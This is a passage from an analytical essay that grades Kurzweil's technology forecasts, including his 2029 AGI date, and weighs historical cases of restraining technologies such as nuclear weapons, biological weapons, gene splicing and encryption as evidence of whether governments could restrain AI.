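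The last of the four predictions was that the best supercomputers would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second, Kurzweil's estimate of the capacity of a human brain. The fastest machines of 2009 managed between one and two quadrillion, and IBM's Sequoia reached 20 quadrillion in 2012. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", and Kurzweil called it essentially correct. Both had a point, because supercomputer speeds were growing exponentially, fast enough to close a tenfold gap in three years.

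Kurzweil defends predictions that came true late by saying that his critics had expected the technologies to take centuries or never arrive, not to arrive a few years later. That is a good answer to someone who doubted that a technology was possible, but a poor one to someone who has to plan for it. Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. A company that had launched a translating telephone in 2009, relying on his book, would probably have failed for the same reason.

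Some of Kurzweil's successes were also easy to predict, but a percentage of correct forecasts gives them as much weight as bold ones. In 1990 he forecast that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. Admirers often cite this as prophetic, but IEEE Spectrum points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. Luu makes a similar complaint about the forecast that deaf people would widely use cochlear implants in 2019, since the number of implants had only kept rising slowly.

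Armstrong's method is the fairest of these because it uses many graders and takes the predictions from the book itself. On that evidence, about a third to two-fifths of Kurzweil's ten-year forecasts came true on time, as did about a quarter of his twenty-year forecasts.

### Software and things to wear

Kurzweil's forecasts about software have held up better than those about objects worn by people or built into their surroundings, as a reader of Armstrong's results noticed in 2020. Speech recognition and translation had become good enough for ordinary conversation only in the previous few years, and the methods available in 1999 gave little sign that they would. By contrast, Kurzweil had expected carbon nanotube chips to be standard by 2019, but manufacturers were still using silicon.

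Kurzweil's forecasts about wearable computers did particularly badly. He expected people in 2009 to have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and suggested that each core of a processor was a separate computer. He also expected glasses that project images onto the retina, and marked this correct because some existed, mainly for soldiers and specialists.

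In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, absorbed into clothing and the environment. According to IEEE Spectrum, this was false if taken literally, and if it meant only that people would use smaller devices, it had already happened, since anyone in the audience could have owned a BlackBerry. Virtual reality was another persistent disappointment, and the assessors marked many of his forecasts about it for 2019 as false.

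The pattern has exceptions, such as Kurzweil's forecasts that by 2019 software would do most teaching and the law would ban unassisted driving on highways. A statistical search for clusters in the grades for the 2019 forecasts found no dominant cluster, so the division between software and hardware is only a rough guide.

One likely reason is that a company can send better software to a billion phones overnight, while glasses have to be manufactured, and people have to want to wear them. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise this as the difference between inventing something and getting a society to adopt it. For example, Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. The technology was ready, but people mostly did not want it. Then in 2020 governments closed schools and offices to slow the spread of covid, a kind of decision that Kurzweil's trends did not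 include, and in many countries the forecast came true within weeks.

### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil regards the falling price of computing as the best evidence for the law of accelerating returns, and his forecasts about it are precise enough to test. He did well at first. In 1999 he wrote that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second by 2009, and he was right by the measure he had chosen. He showed that such a computer was possible by adding up the parts: up to $600 for a graphics card, about $100 for a motherboard and $300 for everything else. Luu refuses to grade the claim because a chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how fast it does useful work.

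Kurzweil's next target was much harder. In 2005 he projected that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second, which he now thought was enough to imitate a human brain. Allowing for inflation, $1,000 in 2005 was worth about $1,560 in 2023. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card at that time, the RTX 4090, had a list price of $1,599. It performed about 8 × 10^13 calculations a second at ordinary precision, less than a hundredth of the target. Nvidia also advertised a peak of 1.3 × 10^15 for the much cruder 8-bit arithmetic that AI systems can use, which is still only about an eighth of the target. The price does not include the rest of the computer.

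Newer chips have not closed the gap. The RTX 5090 went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $1,999, though shops have often charged more. At the list price, $1,000 in 2005 dollars buys about 9 × 10^13 calculations a second at ordinary precision, hardly more than it did two years earlier. With 4-bit arithmetic, which is even less precise, it buys nearly 3 × 10^15. At ordinary precision, the forecast was too high by a factor of more than a hundred. Kurzweil assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would double about once a year. At that pace it would take about seven more years to catch up, but prices have fallen more slowly than he assumed.

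AI has still advanced very quickly, because developers improved their software and bought enormous numbers of chips. Kurzweil now counts software too. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, which Alan transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he multiplied the gains in hardware by the gains in software. But spending, the N in his growth equations, has mattered as well as efficiency. If AGI arrives on his schedule, one reason will be that companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

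### Vinge's thirty years and Kurzweil's 2029

Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, which was impressive but plainly not superhuman in general. Vinge might have replied that the means existed but nobody had yet used them properly, though this would make the forecast almost impossible to refute. His outer limit of 2030 is easier to judge and is still four years away.

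Kurzweil's main forecasts are AGI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He has kept to 2029 since 1999, which is unusual in a field where forecasters tend to push their dates back. He has been less consistent in his forecasts about lifespan. In the Barcelona talk, he recalled a conference at Stanford in 2000 where several hundred experts discussed his 2029 forecast. By his account, about 80% of them agreed that AGI was possible but thought it would take a hundred years.

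Readers had good reasons to distrust any such date. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, taken from a collection going back to 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the author had given a range, and classed 62 of the predictions as expert. Of those 62, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

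Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not detectably improved predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts do well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody had yet seen a human-level AI arrive. A distant date also lets researchers promise something important with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the theory that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

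Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil fits the main pattern, because both were forecasting thirty years ahead, but the study gives no reason to trust them more than anyone else. The evidence from failed predictions is also thin. There were only 15, and the sample is skewed toward short forecasts because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it was set for a date before then.

Another of the study's arguments is now somewhat weaker. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they cannot. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026. AI systems can now supply some of the insights that once made forecasting hopeless, but this does not show how many more insights AGI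 needs.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 69 years later, in 2116. This gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

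By late 2026 the best-known forecasters were expecting AGI at about Kurzweil's date or sooner:

- All the authors of the AI Futures Project's November update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.
- Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026).
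- Shane Legg, another founder, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for AI that can do the thinking tasks people can typically do.

These forecasters know each other's work and rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. Hassabis and Legg also help to run a company that benefits from the expectation. But unlike the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, they have chosen dates near enough that we will soon know whether they were right. They also get some of the feedback that earlier experts lacked, because they can watch AI systems improve from month to month. Kurzweil's date, which looked eccentric in 2000, now looks cautious.

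### What would make 2029 right

Kurzweil has described what he expects in 2029 in several ways, some much harder to satisfy than others. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges in written conversation that it is human. They put up $20,000 and agreed on detailed rules, under which each judge questions each candidate for two hours. Chatbots have already passed versions of the test that last only a few minutes. A computer could pass this longer test and still be unable to do many people's jobs.

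In an October 2024 interview, also described in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that human-level AI would match or surpass what any human can do in every field. This is a far higher standard than matching a typical person, and it is close to superintelligence. An AI in 2029 that could do most professional work, but not the best mathematics or the best surgery planning, would fail this standard but meet the usual definitions of AGI.

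The fairest test is to apply the ordinary meaning of AGI strictly. By the end of 2029, an AI system should meet it without being rescued by people, even on long projects in unfamiliar jobs. A system used only inside a company would count, although outsiders might not learn of it until later. A system that arrived in 2033 would be too late, though Kurzweil disagrees. In a film he made about his ideas, an AI character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he says his vision would still be "essentially correct" in such a case. He is right about the vision, but his forecast would still have the wrong date.

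It is also too early to judge Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. In the 2024 interview, Diamandis asked him why the singularity should take another 16 years if AI reaches human level in 2029 and keeps doubling in power. Kurzweil replied that more human-level intelligence would amplify people but not be the singularity, which requires people to merge with AI and expand their intelligence a millionfold. He also said he expected exponential growth rather than a sudden explosion. In 2025 he called 2045 a conservative estimate.

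Kurzweil's timetable therefore gives governments more time than most current forecasts do. Sixteen years is nearly five times as long as the European Union took to pass the AI Act. If he is right about both dates, he cannot also argue that the last stage will be too quick for legislators. That argument is much stronger for someone who expects superintelligence in 2028.

### What the dates imply about governments

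A forecaster can be right about when a technology will arrive simply because nobody tried to stop it, and then we can't learn from the date whether anyone could have. An example with invented figures shows how much evidence a correct date can provide on this question. Suppose someone thinks governments are as likely to be able to restrain AI as not. There is a 20% chance that they will make a serious attempt, which would work only if they can restrain AI. Without successful restraint, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2029.

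If governments cannot restrain AI, the chance of AGI by 2029 is 60%. If they can, it is 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, because in one case out of five they delay it. Should AGI then arrive on time, the probability that governments could not have restrained it rises from 50% to

0.60/(0.60 + 0.48) ≈ 56%.

If governments were certain not to try to control the takeoff, a correct date would leave the probability of Kurzweil's political claim at 50%. The probability would rise to 100% only if they were certain to try, because any power they had would then have had a visible effect. A correct date is therefore strong evidence for the claim only if governments were trying hard to control the takeoff.

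A missed date would be just as hard to interpret. AGI might fail to arrive by 2029 because governments intervened, or because the technology was harder than people thought. Forecasters evidently think intervention is possible, since the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its dates, and the researchers in the 2023 survey answered on the assumption that science would continue undisturbed.

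Very few of Kurzweil's forecasts test what governments can do, and two of those concern encryption. He predicted that by 2009 nearly all communication would be encrypted with keys available to the authorities, and that many people, including criminals, would add a further layer that the authorities could not break. He marked the claims about government access and the unbreakable layer as correct. As evidence of government access, he cited India's demand that the maker of the BlackBerry hand over its keys or leave the country. If he was right about both, governments gained considerable but incomplete control over an information technology, which supports a weaker conclusion than his claim that regulation has no measurable effect.

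A good record on dates can help governments decide when to prepare. If Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI is about right, they have roughly three years, and preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. A government that prepares for 2029 will have spent some money early if AGI arrives in 2033, but planning for 2033 could leave it without laws, inspectors or an agreement with its rivals if AGI arrives in 2029.

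## Past technologies that states restrained or failed to restrain

Few of Kurzweil's forecasts concerned technologies that anyone was trying to stop, so cases in which states or scientists did try are better evidence of what governments can do. One clear success would refute the claim that nobody can ever hold back a powerful technology, while one failure would show only that restraint sometimes fails. Estimating how often restraint works is much harder because it requires a representative sample of attempts, which nobody has.

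People tend to forget technologies that never arrived. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people remember failures of arms control, while unbuilt weapons become footnotes. Few people now know that the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. This forgetting could make restraint seem less effective than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that states have tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with half. If people remember 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes, they will recall 45 failures and 15 successes, and think that restraint works a quarter of the time.

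People who collect examples of successful restraint can make the opposite mistake and include technologies that stalled for other reasons. This may be true of some cases on Maas's list, as it may be of some on Grace's. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, and says many of them need much more study. He suggests, for instance, that American drivers gave up electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation.

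### The spread of nuclear weapons

The first attempts to control nuclear technology failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with little success. The far more ambitious Baruch Plan of 1946 grew out of a report for the US State Department, whose authors doubted that inspectors alone could stop nations from diverting nuclear fuel to bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added punishments that no great power could veto.

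The United States offered to give up its nuclear bombs once international controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all states to ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. Another also cites secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty as causes.

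*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reports that five days before the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, American intelligence still put the most probable date at mid-1953. A government that plans to use part of its technological lead to work on safety may likewise not know how long that lead is.

Later forecasts were mostly wrong in the other direction. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation" to build atomic weapons once it was able to. President John F. Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might soon be many more nuclear powers than the existing four. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, gave figures that one can compare with what happened:

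| Year | Kennedy's fear | States with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, counting India, which had tested one device |
| 2026 | no figure | 9 |

Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually did, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. In 1966 the analyst Leonard Beaton thought there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995, about four times the actual number.

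Kennedy forecast that this might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban that summer, so he was not simply wrong. But Yusuf finds that forecasters of the period generally looked at which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. Many countries preferred American or Soviet protection to a weapons programme of their own.

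Pessimism about stopping the spread of a technology can limit what governments try to do. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts shared a view of nuclear history that narrowed the range of new policies. A 1975 CIA study quoted by Yusuf recommended only that the United States try to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Since then, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built their first nuclear weapons.

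The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to work towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance by auditing members' nuclear material and inspecting the plants they declare. Iraq evaded these checks by building undeclared plants, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Members then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though states can decline to sign it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

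Still, about seven in ten of the nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered never produced a weapon. Maas counts between 31 and 38 such programmes, and ten states, including South Africa, have built weapons. Many states have gone without a feasible technology of great military value for over fifty years, which is close to the strongest evidence there could be against Vinge and Kurzweil. This restraint did not require a world dictatorship, although enforcement has sometimes meant sanctions or even bombing.

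Nuclear nonproliferation has two limits as a precedent for AI. First, allies such as Japan and West Germany still got some of the benefits of the bomb from an American promise to protect them. Second, the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that were behind, while the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. In a takeoff, a government or treaty would most need to restrain the leaders.

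### Inspections between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually restrained each other and accepted inspections that would have seemed impossible in 1946. The breakthrough was a 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles, as the Arms Control Association's *New START* explains. START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons and gave each side 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

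New START replaced it in 2011, with a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side and 18 inspections a year. Each side declared where its weapons were and kept its declarations up to date. Inspectors could then choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which the hosts covered to hide their design. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that both sides used all 18 inspections in the first year and had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications by sometime in 2012. Satellites supplied most of the information about each side's forces, and the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes inspections as a way to confirm declarations and deter cheating.

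These inspections ended for political reasons, although the methods had worked. The two governments suspended visits during the covid pandemic, Russia stopped taking part in the treaty in 2023 during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI estimates that the world has 12,187 warheads and expects the long decline in numbers to reverse. The NPT is still in force, but its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames a deadlock over Iran.

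Rivals can therefore agree to let each other's inspectors into their most secret bases. But reaching such an agreement took four decades, and by then both sides had built arsenals that the other could not destroy in a first strike. One study in Hatz's review argues that even the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be.

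### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. The United States had renounced its own programme in 1969, the step Joy took as his precedent. US officials thought nuclear weapons deterred attacks well enough.

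The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the states that keep its official records, and it broke the treaty from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Vaccine research made good cover because growing microbes for vaccines takes much the same equipment as growing them for weapons.

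In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the official story plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention then spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001 because it doubted that inspections would catch violators and feared they would expose its companies' secrets.

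Of the four cases, this one supports Vinge most clearly, because the Soviet Union cheated on a joint ban for some seventeen years before anyone could prove it. But Vinge also expected cheating to bring an advantage that others could not ignore, and here it did not. The Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war with its rivals, and the United States did not restart its own programme. Anyone who cheated by secretly building a superintelligence might gain much more.

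### The pause in gene splicing

Scientists were the first to restrain recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The biologists feared that such bacteria might escape and cause disease, perhaps cancer.

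No inspector checked whether laboratories complied, but as far as anyone knows, they all did. Few laboratories could do the work, most of their leaders knew one another, and a researcher who ignored the request would have had trouble publishing. The pause ended in February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions that matched its danger. The Asilomar meeting came seven months after the letter and ten months after Berg's group met to plan it, which may explain Kurzweil's figure of ten.

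In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned the riskiest experiments. Universities set up committees to enforce them, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its federal grants. Companies did not have to comply, though most said they would. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the insulin gene broke the rules by using genetic material that the institutes had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work. As evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared, officials loosened the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

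The pause in gene-splicing research successfully slowed and steered the field while doing it little harm. Bacteria were making human insulin, the field's first major product, by 1978. But the organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological warfare off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons programme was taking up gene splicing in the same years. The pause worked on scientists who published their results but could do little about a government that was hiding its own.

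### Encryption as a munition

The US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Until 1996 it listed most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed the applications. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for some products if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in eight days using computers at the institutions where he worked. Americans could buy versions with 128-bit keys, which would take 2^88 times as long to search.

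The government relied on licensing and the threat of prosecution, and both worked badly against software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a strong encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Books were exempt from the controls, so MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could take overseas and scan. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the government and in 1996 persuaded a federal court that computer code is a form of speech.

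American companies also complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals. In a 1999 survey, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter controls in late 1996. In January 2000, his administration let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length after a review.

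Export controls on encryption had some effect while they lasted. Software companies shipped weak encryption to much of the world in the web's early years, and the National Security Agency presumably read more messages as a result. The controls also left a lasting security flaw. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using export-grade keys that programmers had never removed.

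### Larger collections

Four cases are too few to settle much. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, searched for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years and reports about 40 in *The Futility of Prohibition*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He also discusses the survey in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). A few of the bans lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's ban on ocean-going ships, but Kelly finds that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up. He concludes that they only postpone what they forbid.

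Kelly's chart of how long bans last includes only bans that have ended, so it omits the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Any ban from recent decades can appear only if it was short, so bans would seem to be getting shorter even if they were not. The underlying facts are also uncertain. Kelly says Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century, while Maas gives 250 years, and some historians doubt that it was a real ban at all.

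The research project AI Impacts looked for something slightly different from a ban. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a good deal from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes three that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked the experiments that would have to come first.
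- Nuclear power would have saved some countries $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year if they had not restricted it. Italy banned it, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the covid pandemic. Ethics committees rarely approve them.

AI Impacts' summary of the project, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. Regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse. A company that defied them would lose its reputation as well as its licence. AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of the evidence is that the benefits of these technologies mostly go to society at large. Pfizer would not have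 earned trillions of dollars by ending the pandemic a month sooner, so it is unclear how much temptation anyone resisted.

The cases are better evidence against Kurzweil's claim that only totalitarian rule could stop a technology, as AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues. Italy banned nuclear power and remained a democracy. But it kept importing electricity from French nuclear plants, and a ban on superintelligence would not work if one country could opt out.

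### Features that made restraint easier

The table compares the most advanced AI with the four main cases. The entries are rough judgments, and those for gene splicing describe it in the 1970s, while those for encryption describe it in the 1990s.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Gene splicing | Encryption | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce physical inputs** | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes to train, much less to run |
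| **Visible facilities** | Mostly | No | No | No | Yes, but their use is hard to see |
| **Few actors** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Few leaders, many followers |
| **Military value** | Very high | Doubtful | Low | High | High |
| **Commercial demand** | For power, not bombs | None | Small at first | High | Very high |
| **Agreement on the danger** | Strong | Strong | Strong enough to pause | Weak | Weak |
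| **Result** | Spread slowed | One huge violation | Slowed, then loosened | Mostly abandoned | |

With six features and only four cases, many explanations fit equally well, but the comparison makes some simple ones unlikely. High military value does not rule out restraint, because nuclear weapons had the highest military value in the table, and that gave the superpowers a strong reason to stop other states from getting them. Agreement on the danger is not enough to ensure restraint, since the Soviet Union was making biological weapons by the tonne while almost every government condemned them.

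Scarce inputs and visible facilities seem to make verification much easier. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to make, yet Iraq still hid its programme for years. Biological weapons and software are much easier to hide. Commercial demand probably did most to end US export controls on encryption, because it gave rich American companies a reason to fight the controls and foreign companies a reason to sell what American companies could not export.

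### Where AI fits

Training the most advanced AI, like making a nuclear bomb, takes scarce equipment and large plants, so many proposals to restrain it start with controls on chips. A finished AI model is more like the encryption program PGP, a file that someone can steal, publish or copy with little effort. Hatz reports that even supporters of hardware controls accept that nuclear weapons have no real parallel to this. A government would therefore be far more likely to stop a system before its developer trains it than after it leaks.

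Finding the data centres is also easier than working out what they are computing. AI Impacts observes that an inspector would soon recognise a nuclear power plant under construction, but might not be able to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. An AI inspector would have to find out what a computation was for, which is closer to telling a weapons laboratory from a vaccine factory than to counting warheads, as START inspectors did.

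Commercial demand makes AI much more like the encryption case. Maas points out that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and offered nothing profitable to sell along the way, or when one institution controlled it. Neither is true of AI. The 2023 open letter asked AI laboratories for a pause similar to the biologists', but none of the leading laboratories stopped. Berg's colleagues had careers at stake, but hardly any of them had a company, whereas AI developers have investors to repay.

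People agree less about the danger of AI than they did about that of nuclear weapons, and several studies that Hatz reviews attribute this to the fact that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. The shock of the bomb made radical proposals respectable for a few years. An AI disaster might do the same, and AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite accidents from decades ago. But what people would demand after a disaster is hard to predict, and a government that waits for one may have little time left to use the authority it gains.

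AI might also have to be restrained more strictly than nuclear weapons have been. Having nine nuclear states instead of 25 is a considerable achievement, because the danger grows with the number of states and none of the nine has used the bomb in war since 1945. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, an AI agreement that worked only as well as the NPT would not be enough.

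### Delay as a form of control

Slowing a technology is a kind of control, although Kelly sees prohibitions as defeated because they are "in effect postponements". A short delay can be enough. Biologists needed only seven months to agree on precautions. The CIA's modest advice in 1975 to delay new nuclear powers looks wise half a century later, because many of the countries on its list of suspects, including Brazil, Argentina, Taiwan and South Korea, lost interest or gave in to pressure before they had a weapon.

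The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. The scientists at Asilomar had a specific problem, keeping bacteria from escaping and surviving, and they could test solutions in the laboratory. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to live outside it. Researchers who paused AI would have to work out how to keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and nobody knows whether that would take two years or fifty. They might also need to experiment on advanced systems, which a strict ban would prevent.

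Delay also causes harm, as More argued in his reply to Joy. If AI Impacts is right about the covid trials, delaying vaccination by a month or two killed many thousands of people. How such losses compare with the risk of going ahead depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, which cannot be judged from the historical cases.

Limiting the use of a technology can sometimes also delay its development. The cost of a new technology tends to fall by a constant fraction each time its total production doubles. At 20% per doubling, a tenfold increase in production roughly halves the cost. AI Impacts reports that nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when new rules and public opposition reduced the number of plants. Builders then had fewer chances to learn, so plants stayed expensive and even fewer customers wanted them.

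Restricting the sale of AI might slow its development in the same way, by cutting off income and experience with customers. The effect would probably be weaker because AI developers can learn a lot by using their systems on their own research. An electricity company could learn to build cheaper reactors only by building them where everyone could see.

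## Rules on altering human biology

Kurzweil's remark that ethical debates are like stones in a stream, and have not held technology up for even a week, circulates in two versions. The one on quotation sites such as QuotesLyfe is about "biological technologies" and has no date or source. The version dated January 2020 in *Responses to contrarianism in AI* omits the word "biological", so it sounds like a claim about all technology. Kurzweil had expressed the same view earlier in Rothstein and Kurzweil's *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a discussion printed in *Partisan Review*, where he said that people occasionally put up little boundaries but "progress flows around them".

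Human biology is a fair place to test whether governments can control a technology. There is demand for altering it, because most people want to be healthy and live longer, and some would like to be cleverer. Governments have also passed laws against particular techniques, whereas most of the computing rules Kurzweil had in mind served other purposes. The result also matters for his date of 2045, because he expects people to reach superintelligence by merging with machines.

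### The dispute of 2002

In 2002 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama published *Our Posthuman Future*, which called for state regulation of biotechnology. Gregory Stock, who ran a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the opposite side in *Redesigning Humans: Our Inevitable Genetic Future*. Fitzpatrick noted in *Body politics* (2002) that both men expected designer babies and decades of extra life but disagreed about whether to welcome them. The philosopher A. C. Grayling, reviewing the two books together in *Men or Supermen*, wrote that scientists would be able to engineer genetically enhanced children within a decade. They could not, and much of the argument was therefore about technologies that were further away than anyone involved supposed.

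In *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk about his book of the same name, Fukuyama (2002) mainly wanted governments to steer technology towards therapy and away from redesigning people. In an article summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?*, he admitted that regulation brings inefficiencies "and even pathologies", but he thought only formal government control could address the problem of biotechnology.

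*The clone wars* is a week-long debate between Stock and Fukuyama that the magazine *Reason* ran on its website in March 2002. "No laws will stop this," Stock wrote. He argued that embryo selection is a by-product of ordinary medical research, leaves no trail, and is feasible in thousands of laboratories. In his view, governments that have failed to keep people from harmful drugs have no hope of keeping them from treatments that many consider beneficial. The rich would travel for treatment, as affluent Germans were already doing to have their embryos screened. Stock also thought governments could afford to wait for problems to appear, since reproductive technologies cannot suddenly kill large numbers of people as nuclear weapons can. That argument is reasonable for fertility clinics but would be a poor reason to wait in the case of superintelligence.

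Fukuyama conceded that if a technology proved safe, cheap, effective and highly desirable, government could not stop it and probably should not try. That is most of what Kurzweil's argument requires. But every new medical technology starts out unsafe, expensive or ineffective, and Fukuyama thought governments could do a lot in that period. They already slow medical progress for ethical reasons, for instance by forbidding doctors to infect people deliberately. He compared a ban on cloning people to the ban on incest, which would still serve its purpose if a few rich people evaded it abroad.

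His example of drugs such as Ritalin was weaker. He said the United States permits their use for therapy and prohibits it for enhancement. In a 2015 review of surveys, Kari Benson and colleagues estimated that 17% of American college students misuse such stimulants. Once a drug is widely available, a rule about what people take it for is hard to enforce.

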